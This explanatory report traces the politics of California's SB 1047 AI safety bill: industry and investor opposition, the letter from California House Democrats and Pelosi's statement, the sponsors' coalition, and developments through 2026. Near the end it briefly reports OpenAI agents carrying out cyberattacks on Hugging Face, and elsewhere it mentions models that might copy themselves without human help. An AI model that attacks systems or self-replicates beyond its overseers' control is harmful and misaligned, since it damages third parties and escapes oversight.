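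Some opponents had interests they did not always mention. Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the bill would damage the state's young AI industry. Context reported that she had founded a start-up in April, since valued at a billion dollars, with significant backing from Andreessen Horowitz. Li denied any conflict of interest and said she believed a healthy technology industry was good for the country. She had held similar views on open research for years, so the investment may not explain them, but readers of her article would have wanted to know about it.

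Wiener and his supporters rejected the prediction that companies would leave California. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called such threats "just theatre", and Wiener recalled that the industry had made the same threat over the state's 2018 privacy law and then stayed. Start-ups mostly opposed SB 1047. A few technology companies supported it, including the AI start-ups Imbue and Magic and the software company Notion, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, whose movement takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously.

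### Democratic donors on the same side

Many investors who fund Democrats opposed SB 1047, which suggests that opposition did not come mainly from the tech right. Ron Conway, an early investor in many well-known start-ups, had supported both Newsom and Wiener but fought the bill. So did Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, who was deeply involved in San Francisco's internal Democratic disputes. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and one of the party's biggest donors, praised Newsom's "leadership" after the veto. The National Venture Capital Association, which represents hundreds of firms and the companies they invest in, had asked for the veto on 12 September (NVCA, 2024).

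The bill's financial backers were just as mixed politically. Quach reported that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and large Democratic donor, had given millions to the Center for AI Safety. The table groups a few of the wealthiest people involved by their 2024 politics.

| Politics in 2024 | Backed the bill or a group behind it | Opposed the bill or praised the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Supported Trump | Musk | Andreessen, Horowitz |
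| Gave to Democrats | Moskovitz | Conway, Hoffman |

How these people voted does not predict which side they took. Their business interests are a better predictor, at least for investors as a group. Venture capital firms make most of their money from a few companies that grow very quickly, so they have good reason to dislike any rule that might slow growth or discourage a buyer. They also depend on a steady supply of cheap AI models for the start-ups they fund to build on.

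Business interests explain the positions of individuals less well. According to Transformer, Conway had stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer of open models, and these companies had quite different views on the bill. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Musk owned a company that the bill would have regulated. Musk and Moskovitz differed from the others in believing that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Andreessen and Casado thought that such fears were exaggerated and that slowing the technology was the real danger. People who agreed with Andreessen and Casado tended to oppose the bill whether they gave to Trump or to Harris.

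### What the companies wrote

Meta was the first large developer to attack the bill in detail. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described it as the company's first public attack on state AI regulation. Sherman objected that the bill required developers to meet standards that didn't exist, since nobody had agreed on tests for the dangers it listed, and called its demands on open-source developers "unrealistic". Both complaints reflected Meta's position as the largest American company giving away powerful models. Wiener replied that the bill didn't cover start-ups or ban open source.

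In a July letter, Google complained of SB 1047's uncertain definitions and harsh penalties, and predicted that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Context quoted the letter as specifically criticising the liability provisions. That supports the view of Encode Justice's Sunny Gandhi, who told CalMatters that technology companies were frightened because "liability is alien to tech".

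OpenAI (2024) gave a different reason. In a letter to Wiener of 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear threats were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them, and that fifty states with different rules would weaken the country against China. He was content for states to legislate on deepfakes and biased hiring software.

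Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill". Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the new state board but objected to California running them, not to what they would do. To support his warning about companies leaving the state, Kwon cited Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley. Altman had asked Congress for regulation in 2023, so Kwon's letter did not openly contradict OpenAI's earlier position. But it meant that the company's support for binding rules depended on Congress, which had shown few signs of passing any.

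On the same day, Anthropic (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. In July the company had offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. Amodei now told Newsom that the amended version was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposals, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. The letter did not formally endorse the bill, but Newsom could have read it as an AI company's approval for signing.

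Amodei liked the requirement that developers publish safety protocols and tell the truth about them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had such policies, he wrote, but some companies had none, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. He also approved of linking a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol, because that would reward companies for finding out what worked. He still worried, mainly, that the state could intervene before any harm occurred, through court orders or binding rules for auditors.

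He also wrote that the whistleblower protection was too broad. This is a little surprising, since Anthropic was the large developer most sympathetic to the bill, and Meta, Google and Microsoft had said almost nothing about whistleblowers in their own long letters, according to Local News Matters. Perhaps companies that wanted to defeat the bill saw no advantage in attacking its most popular part, while Anthropic was still trying to improve the text.

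Amodei and Kwon disagreed most clearly about Congress. Kwon preferred a federal law. Amodei accepted that the federal government might, in theory, be the best regulator of these risks, but he expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. California's bill would have been largely unnecessary if a federal law had been close to passing, but Congress has still not passed one.

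### Whether large companies were behind the bill

Critics of SB 1047 often called it regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading companies shape regulation for their own benefit. Their theory was that the largest developers wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Ramaswamy argued that the bill would help big technology companies because they had "armies of lawyers" to handle the certificates, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel.

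There is little sign that the largest companies planned SB 1047. Trade groups opposed it in a joint letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 8 May, before the Senate had passed it and before most of the public campaign. The letter was published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI then opposed the bill under their own names. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That lobbying also covered dozens of other policies, so the amount spent on SB 1047 is unknown, but none of it seems to have gone on supporting the bill.

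Among the large developers, only Anthropic could plausibly be suspected of using the bill to keep out competitors, because Wiener accepted many of its suggestions. Yet it had asked him to abolish the proposed regulator and to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. Such a company would have had more reason to ask for a strict licensing system. Amodei also pointed out that the thresholds largely exempted smaller companies, and the figures support him. If an annual audit cost $1 million, it would have added at most 1 percent to the computing bill for the cheapest covered model.

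Another version of the charge concerned Hendrycks. Pirate Wires' *Newsom vetoes SB 1047 AI bill* says the site revealed in July that he had co-founded a new company selling AI safety compliance. The bill required outside audits, so he might have profited from a law that his own organisation was sponsoring. This was a conflict of interest, and Hendrycks responded by giving up his stake. Of everyone on the bill's side, he came closest to Yandle's bootlegger. But one man's stake in a small start-up can't explain why the bill had so many other supporters.

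SB 1047 might still have helped large companies without their having planned it. Mozilla worried that AI was already becoming "closed and consolidated in the hands of a few large, tech companies" and that the bill would make this worse, according to LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*. If developers had stopped releasing open models, more start-ups would have had to pay OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for access to closed ones. This concern about competition is serious, but OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, even though they would have been among the main winners. They evidently expected the costs of liability and state supervision to outweigh any gain.

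A simpler explanation for the opposition is that large companies dislike being liable. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the whole episode to this. The explanation fits Google's letter and much of Meta's, though OpenAI's argument about federal power deserves to be considered on its merits. The idea of self-serving regulation has still survived. It appeared in a June 2026 headline about Anthropic and OpenAI in the libertarian magazine Reason, *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!*

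### Musk and xAI in 2025 and 2026

Musk joined Trump's administration in January 2025 to cut government spending, and did not publicly object when Trump repealed Biden's AI order that month. If he hoped to persuade Trump to regulate AI, he had made little visible progress by the time he left in May. In September 2026, CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported that Trump answered calls for new safeguards by saying the country only needed a "SMART PRESIDENT".

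xAI, meanwhile, accepted some safety rules and fought others. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and a final version in August, which brought it closer to what SB 1047 would have required. In July it agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, but rejected the rest of the code as harmful to innovation. At the end of that year it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Newsom had signed that law the day before he vetoed SB 1047. None of this contradicts Musk's endorsement, because the data law has little to do with catastrophes. It does show that his support for AI regulation had always been narrower than his post suggested.

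By mid-2026 Musk preferred that companies regulate one another. In July he told The Economist that the leading developers should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk wanted competitors to review the most advanced models before release, with government intervention only as a last resort. His proposal kept SB 1047's idea that someone should examine a dangerous model before its public release, but dropped the attorney general's role, the outside auditors and the penalties. The reviewers would also be companies with a commercial reason to delay a rival's product, or to go easy on it in exchange for the same treatment.

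Musk went further in September, speaking at a G20 meeting of ministers in North Carolina. Knudsen (2026), in *Musk kritiserer Europas KI-reguleringer*, a report in the Norwegian technology newspaper Digi.no, reported that he criticised European rules for seriously delaying AI, despite his earlier warnings about the technology. Yang (2026), in *Elon Musk's AI safety push clashes with regulation*, saw a conflict between the two positions. They are easier to reconcile if Musk still fears AI but has lost any faith he had in governments to control it.

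That would put Musk at odds with some executives who had once wanted less regulation than he did. In June, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were now calling his improvised crackdown on their industry worse than anything Biden had proposed. Musk was moving the other way. *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum user's summary of his G20 speech, reported that he wanted new technologies to be "default legal" and complained that heavy regulation favoured established companies over start-ups. If the summary is accurate, he was by then making much the same argument Andreessen Horowitz had made against SB 1047.

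## Nancy Pelosi and California's Democrats in Congress

The nine US House Democrats who publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 were all from California. Eight signed a letter asking Governor Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, issued a statement against it the next day. The nine made up less than a quarter of the state's 40 House Democrats and about 4 percent of House Democrats nationally. Most Democrats in Washington seem never to have taken a public position on the bill.

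The nine congressional Democrats' opposition still mattered because Newsom could more easily veto a bill his own party had passed when Pelosi and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee were on record against it.

### The letter and Pelosi's statement

Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat from San Jose, organised the letter. She had already sent Scott Wiener her objections on 7 August, and Ro Khanna, another Silicon Valley member, had published a critical statement on 13 August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites both.

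Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa also signed the letter of 15 August. The eight signatories acknowledged that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. They concluded that SB 1047 created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit".

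An Assembly committee approved Wiener's amendments the same day, which made parts of the letter out of date. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas that the changes had improved the bill but the legislature should still reject it. They supported the whistleblower protections, the public reporting rules and research through CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. They opposed the core of the bill, the duty to test models for catastrophic harms and prevent them.

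Pelosi's statement of 16 August was much less detailed. According to The Voice of San Francisco, she said that she and many others in Congress considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and she called it "more harmful than helpful". She relied heavily on Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whom she described as California's top AI academic, and repeated Li's warning about innovation.

According to The American Prospect, this appears to have been the first time in Pelosi's decades in Congress that she opposed a state bill by a fellow Democrat. It was also a change in how she treated Wiener. In 2018 she had joined him in San Francisco to promote his bill on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, so she evidently had no general objection to states regulating technology. *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (2018),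 from her office, records her asking the audience to applaud his "great leadership".

### Their arguments and the sponsors' replies

Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, answered all nine members on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors.

The members' main objection was that nobody yet knew how to test for the dangers listed in the bill. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". Lofgren had gone further in her letter to Wiener, which Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* quotes, claiming that the bill made companies follow guidance that industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had not yet produced.

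Gandhi replied that the bill contained no such requirement and that NIST had issued detailed guidance in July. The final text supports this reply, since it directed developers to consider federal guidance but did not require them to follow it. But the members were right about the science, because developers had no agreed way to determine whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

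Lofgren and Eshoo concluded from this that California lacked the evidence for such a restrictive law. But Gandhi thought that waiting for perfect information was itself dangerous, and that a legal duty would push developers to improve their tests. The bill's standard of reasonable care fits Gandhi's view fairly well, although it would have left companies unsure what a court would accept.

The eight members of Congress wrote that developers of open models could not reasonably be expected to control everything users did with their products. Lofgren and Eshoo added that the bill would encourage companies to keep powerful models closed, which would prevent researchers from inspecting them and small firms from building on them. In response, Gandhi cited the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the limits on the shutdown rule. These provisions reassured people adapting someone else's model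 more than they reassured Meta.

Lofgren and Eshoo also doubted that a state could contain open models, because somebody could release one elsewhere and Californians could download it. They underestimated the bill's reach. As Gandhi pointed out, it applied to every company doing business in California, so Meta could not have escaped it by releasing a model from Texas. But a foreign developer with no business in the state could have escaped it, and California could have done little about that.

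Lofgren feared that companies would move away or withhold their models from Californians. She cited Meta's recent decision not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. A company could not have avoided the bill by moving its headquarters; it would have had to give up doing business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that they didn't expect an exodus, and one called the idea "complete nonsense".

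The members also wanted Washington to write the rules. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. They considered AI different because the United States had to protect its lead over China and because only the federal government could negotiate international rules. To prevent biological or chemical attacks, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. Such controls make sense, but they would not address cyberattacks, which SB 1047 also covered.

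Gandhi replied that Congress could override California whenever it passed a law of its own. Wiener said that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks", according to a San Francisco Chronicle story that Government Technology republished. This was the sponsors' strongest answer, because the members were asking California to defer to a federal law that did not exist.

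Their last objection was that the bill dealt with speculative dangers and neglected real ones. In the letter to Newsom, they complained of "hypothetical existential risks", and Lofgren had listed discrimination, job losses and environmental damage in an earlier letter among the problems that Wiener had ignored. Gandhi agreed that California needed laws against deepfakes and misinformation but saw no reason to choose between those and SB 1047. The legislature was working on both. Wiener explained in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* that California prefers separate bills for separate issues, and a lawyer told Roll Call that Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that year.

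The charge that the dangers were hypothetical was harder to answer in 2024. Gandhi cited a study in which researchers had modified GPT-4 to carry out rudimentary hacking, which was far less serious than an attack on a power grid. But the bill was meant for models not yet built, so the limits of existing ones proved little. Supporters also did not have to believe that AI could go rogue. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor, gave the example of hackers or foreign states using AI to disable infrastructure.

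### Progressives and moderates on the same letter

The signers came from opposite ends of the Democratic Party. Khanna, who had co-chaired Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, and Barragán belonged to the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Peters, Bera and Correa belonged to the New Democrat Coalition, a group of business-friendly moderates. Correa was also one of the Blue Dogs, the most conservative Democrats in the House.

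Khanna's statement shows how a progressive could reach the same conclusion as a Blue Dog. He wanted AI rules that protected workers and addressed inequality, starting with clear labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy law and "serious antitrust provisions". These measures would have affected far more companies than SB 1047. He opposed the bill because he thought it would be ineffective and would punish small businesses, although its cost thresholds excluded nearly all of them. The joint letter combined a similar complaint about neglected harms with warnings about competitiveness, which are more common among moderates.

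Both progressives and moderates in the delegation signed the letter, and others from each group did not. The split therefore did not follow the party's usual left–right line, and neither label predicts where a member stood.

### Explaining the opposition

The members said they had studied the subject and opposed the bill because they thought it was wrong. This explanation was most credible from Lofgren and Eshoo, who had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, one of the first federal AI laws. Their letter cited 15 Science Committee hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. The committee's Democratic staff, which included scientists and engineers, had prepared a memo on Wiener's amendments.

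Lofgren and Eshoo's sources also suggest that they were not simply repeating industry arguments. They cited the linguist Emily Bender and the AI auditing researcher Deborah Raji. Both are prominent among AI ethics advocates, who are mainly concerned with present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Many of these advocates regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction. Lofgren and Eshoo did not cite Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, the best-known scientists who supported the bill.

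They also overstated some of their evidence. They wrote that statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of emergent abilities and "sparks" of general intelligence in language models. The paper they cited argued that apparently sudden jumps in ability often came from how researchers scored the models. That argument matters for predicting what a model will do, but it is not evidence that future models will be safe.

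Committee work may also have given members a reason to protect federal authority. Besides Lofgren on Science, four signers (Eshoo, Peters, Cárdenas and Barragán) sat on Energy and Commerce, the other House committee most likely to write AI law. A strong California statute would have limited their choices, since Congress would have had to accept, copy or override it. State legislators had no such stake and could treat the bill as an ordinary request from a colleague. The members said openly that Congress should regulate AI, but the idea that they were defending their own influence is an inference. It also does not explain why Ted Lieu of Los Angeles, who co-chaired the House task force on AI, did not sign.

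The nine Democrats' districts only partly explain their opposition to the bill. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented Silicon Valley, and Pelosi represented San Francisco, so four of the nine had many AI companies or their employees nearby. The other five came from San Diego, the Los Angeles area, Orange County and the Sacramento suburbs. Most Assembly members from San Francisco and Silicon Valley, who faced many of the same voters, supported the bill.

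Gandhi accused the nine of ignoring their constituents, citing a poll in which 77 percent supported SB 1047. The American Prospect reported that a sponsor of the bill had commissioned a poll with that result, so the figure deserves some caution. But the poll that both sides had helped to word also found a large majority in favour. If the members were responding to their districts, they were listening more to local employers than to voters.

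The American Prospect examined the 20 largest career contributors to each of the three Silicon Valley members. It found that leading AI companies and investors, including their employees, had given more than $2.7 million, and software companies in trade groups opposed to the bill had given another $1.5 million. Together this was nearly half of the money from those top contributors. Google, where Lofgren's daughter worked on the legal team, was the largest source, at almost $1 million.

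These figures cover whole careers, and many donors were constituents who worked in technology. They also leave out donors beyond the top 20, so the industry did not necessarily supply half of all the members' funds. Nobody has produced evidence that a donor asked for the letter. The American Prospect noted that the letter's language closely resembled that of industry lobbyists, which could reflect lobbying, shared beliefs or both. By their own account, Lofgren and Eshoo's staff regularly consulted companies and venture capitalists as well as academics and civil society.

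Pelosi had a more direct financial interest. Her 2023 disclosure showed that her household owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Her husband bought about $2.4 million of Nvidia shares in June and July 2024. Whether these holdings influenced her is undocumented. The bill would have affected the companies differently. Google fought it, Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position, and Nvidia mainly sold chips to the developers the bill would have regulated.

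Politico reported that a political rivalry with Wiener might have influenced Pelosi's position on the bill. In August 2024, people in San Francisco politics expected him to run for her House seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. Pelosi rejected the idea on KQED, saying that those behind the story "don't know what they're talking about" and that her position had nothing to do with elections.

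Later events make the rivalry more plausible but don't prove that it affected Pelosi's statement. In a 2026 story carried by ABC 17 News, Wiener said his relationship with Pelosi had become "a little bit strained". He had already made it clear that he would not wait for her to announce her retirement before running, and that he would not step aside for Christine, who ran for his state Senate seat instead. Pelosi endorsed another candidate for her House seat, but Wiener won it in November, as CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reported.

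None of this can explain the other eight, who had nothing to gain from choosing Pelosi's successor and had published their letter before she spoke. Conviction and committee work are the best explanation on the record for their opposition, and the industry's closeness probably made those convictions more comfortable to hold. Pelosi may have shared their view and also been glad to see Wiener lose. She could have opposed the bill without a family motive, since colleagues she respected already did, but their letter does not explain why she broke with her usual practice over this bill.

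### What they have done since

Lofgren welcomed the veto the same day. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated that AI was a federal matter and said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy non-profit, soon wrote to Pelosi and other opponents of the bill, asking them to pass federal versions of the provisions they had praised, especially whistleblower protection (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

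By November 2025, three of the nine, Pelosi, Khanna and Bera, no longer thought that states should wait. They joined dozens of House Democrats in opposing federal attempts to block state AI laws. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), they complained that the federal government had yet to enact "or even seriously discuss" a comprehensive AI safety law. Gandhi had told them much the same thing fifteen months earlier. They also praised SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier AI developers, as a "common-sense framework".

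This was a change on federal deference, but not necessarily on SB 1047, because SB 53 was a milder law. Democrats also had a partisan reason to defend California, since Donald Trump was preparing an order against state AI rules. Luz Rivas, who had voted against SB 1047 in the Assembly before winning a House seat, signed as well. The signers of the 2024 letter again did not divide by ideology, as Bera, a moderate, signed and Barragán, a progressive, did not. Lofgren, Peters and Correa did not sign either, but that alone does not show that they wanted to block state laws. Eshoo and Cárdenas had left Congress.

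Peters moved closer to the federal solution that the 2024 letter had favoured. In June 2026 he helped Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, release a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to ArcaMax. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the draft would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Peters had signed the 2024 letter, which criticised California for concentrating on such risks, but he now backed federal rules for them.

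Lofgren continued to work on standards and research. Later that June she was the senior Democrat at a Science Committee session on ten AI bills, which she said addressed AI's "challenges and opportunities" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2026). The committee voted unanimously to make the federal government's AI testing centre permanent in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The vote fit her argument that testing methods had to improve first. But the federal alternative was developing slowly, and Congress had given the centre at most $10 million for the year, a tenth of the minimum computing cost of a single model covered by SB 1047.

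The danger that the eight had called hypothetical looked less so by September 2026, after OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to pass AI legislation in response to such "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Three of the ten were Californians: Obernolte, Lieu and Sara Jacobs, a San Diego Democrat. None of the ten had signed the letter against SB 1047.

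## AI safety advocates, unions, Hollywood and the left-wing press

The House Democrats who opposed SB 1047 complained that it ignored the harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination and lost jobs. Yet several large unions and the National Organization for Women (NOW), the country's best-known feminist group, supported it. They joined a campaign that AI safety advocates had begun, and many of them backed the bill for reasons that had little to do with biological weapons or AI escaping human control.

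### What the three sponsors wanted

In California a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are outside organisations that help write and promote it. Scott Wiener got the idea for SB 1047 partly from "AI salons" he attended in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the technology's future. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, credited the three sponsors with much of its detail and support.

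The Center for AI Safety wanted to prevent catastrophes. In 2023 it organised a statement in which hundreds of experts and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When SB 1047 reached its first committee, the center passed on a warning from METR, a non-profit that had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR believed developers now needed to check whether each more capable model could copy itself without human help or cause catastrophic harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee included this argument in its analysis of the bill. The bill's main provisions, on testing, security and release, gave the center what it wanted.

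Encode Justice came to support the same provisions after starting with a cause typical of AI ethics advocates. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised assessments of each defendant's risk. By 2024 the group was asking for tests before release, protection against hackers, limits on dangerous abilities and monitoring after release. It told the committee that leading companies already did much of this.

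Encode Justice mainly added people. It had about a thousand young members around the world, and it later recruited many of the actors who supported the bill. Revanur's concerns have kept changing. In notes on an interview with her, Qureshi described her as increasingly worried that the executive branch would understand powerful AI before courts and legislatures did, and so gain power over them.

Economic Security California Action had no background in AI safety. It belongs to a national non-profit that campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against monopolies, and it wanted to reduce the largest companies' control of the AI market. According to Alexander, the group came up with CalCompute, the public computing cluster. "Apparently someone made some kind of deal," he wrote, and the group's proposals went into a single bill with those of the safety advocates. His account relies on anonymous supporters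 of SB 1047, and he seems not to have known the deal's terms.

The bill's spring version supports him, because it contained a section on prices that had nothing to do with catastrophes. It would have required developers who sold access to covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform price lists, and barred them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. Economic Security California Action defended the section in the Judiciary Committee's analysis, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models and also owned businesses that competed with their customers, so they could give some competitors better deals than others.

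CalCompute was meant to address the shortage of computing power outside large companies. The committee cited a Washington Post report that Meta planned to acquire 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. The same report quoted Fei-Fei Li complaining that the public sector lagged far behind industry in resources and talent. A few months later, Li was one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047, the bill that proposed CalCompute.

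Hardly anyone objected to CalCompute itself. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed SB 1047, praised it. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, worried about its funding because the state could accept private donations, which would probably come from the companies the bill regulated. In June Wiener promised the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee that he would place the cluster in the state's university system instead of the Department of Technology, but the final text provided only for a plan for the cluster.

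AI safety advocates therefore gave up little in the bargain. In exchange for a popular proposal that cost the companies little, they gained a partner who could present SB 1047 as a measure against corporate power. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Teri Olle, the group's director, said it was "long past due" to hold large technology companies accountable for their "unchecked power". On the safety side, Nathan Calvin also made the alliance easier by saying that supporters did not have to believe in killer machines. The sponsors did not need to agree about which danger was worst, because testing and legal liability would constrain the same few companies either way.

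### How the coalition grew

The coalition was still narrow when the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first vote on 2 April. The committee's analysis lists 38 supporters besides the sponsors, most of them AI safety groups, university clubs, start-ups and small investors. The only two familiar names in state politics were the Iron Workers' district council for California and a state branch of Indivisible, a network of progressive activists. The nine opponents were all business associations.

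By the time of the veto, the sponsors had far more powerful allies. Their joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the food workers' union UFCW, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. The longer list in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* adds the Latino Community Foundation and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. It also claims that over 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill.

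It is unclear what the unions expected to gain from SB 1047, which did not protect jobs, restrict automation or give workers a say in how employers used AI. The closest thing to a labour provision was its whistleblower protection, which covered employees and contractors of AI developers but few members of the unions on the list. Most of the unions probably saw the bill as a way to establish that the state could regulate AI companies at all. No union appears to have opposed it.

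### What the endorsements were about

SAG-AFTRA's support is easier to explain, because the union had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI and wanted to stop studios from replacing actors with digital copies. Alexander got the impression from its letter to Newsom that the union objected mainly to AI copying members' voices and taking their work, and would support almost any bill against AI, even an unrelated one. SB 1047 would not have stopped AI from doing either, because it was aimed at harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

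Two other bills dealt with the union's problem directly, and Newsom signed them at SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles headquarters on 17 September. According to the union, AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent to the use of a digital replica, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers. Signing them probably weakened the union's influence over SB 1047, because Newsom had already given it the laws it most wanted and could veto the safety bill without looking hostile to actors.

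NOW and Fund Her, which raises money for women running for state office, also wrote to Newsom. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published their letters alongside SAG-AFTRA's. Nothing in SB 1047 dealt specifically with women, so the two groups were supporting it as a general safety measure, while the actors were reacting to a threat to their own members' work.

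Other advocates linked the bill to their existing causes. ParentsTogether Action (2024), a campaign group for families, told Newsom that parents were "always playing catch up" with new dangers, from social media to gun violence. It blamed forces that cared little for children while continuing "to amass money and power". Economic Security California Action made a similar argument about corporate power, but focused on small companies rather than children. Two days later a group of organisations asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, a bill on disclosing training data. They opened by praising his record on women's rights and climate change.

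The entertainment industry's open letter followed on 24 September. More than 120 actors and producers signed it, including J. J. Abrams, Mahershala Ali and Shonda Rhimes, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. They thanked Newsom for the two replica laws but wrote that their new request was different because SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone."

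Alexander took this as evidence of real interest in existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. He pointed to a few people in show business who had long taken such risks seriously. One was Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom he described as a long-time effective altruist and whose wife, as a member of OpenAI's board, had voted to remove Sam Altman. Another was Adam McKay, who directed *Don't Look Up*, a film about people ignoring an object on course to destroy the Earth.

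Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, had a lower opinion of the signatories. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, he wrote that they knew little about catastrophic risk and that some dismissed it altogether. In his view, they simply disliked AI. He and Alexander could both be right, since the more than one hundred signatories could include a few people who have thought about extinction for years and many who are angry about their contracts.

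### Whether the endorsements came in time

Most of the famous endorsements came too late to affect the legislature, which finished with the bill on 29 August.

| Supporters | Date | Stage of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers, Indivisible | By 2 April | Before the first committee vote |
| SEIU, UFCW, California Federation of Labor Unions | Between April and 29 September | Unclear |
| SAG-AFTRA, NOW, Fund Her | Letters published 11 September | On Newsom's desk |
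| ParentsTogether Action | 17 September | On Newsom's desk |
| More than 120 entertainment figures | 24 September | Five days before the veto |

SB 1047 cleared the Senate in May with a coalition made up largely of AI safety groups, so support from actors and women's groups cannot explain why it passed so easily. The lack of union opposition probably helped more, because Democratic legislators in Sacramento are reluctant to go against unions.

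The late endorsements could only have influenced Newsom, and he vetoed the bill anyway. They may still have made the veto more politically damaging for him. If only AI safety groups had backed the bill, his veto would have disappointed a small number of people, few of whom had much power in Democratic politics. By late September, he was also going against a large part of the state's labour movement and some of the party's most famous supporters.

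### Support from left-wing magazines

Socialists had often treated warnings about superintelligent AI as a kind of advertising that exaggerated the technology's power and distracted people from what companies were doing with it. Alexander had expected the left to reject any alliance with people like him, so the fairness of the socialist coverage surprised him.

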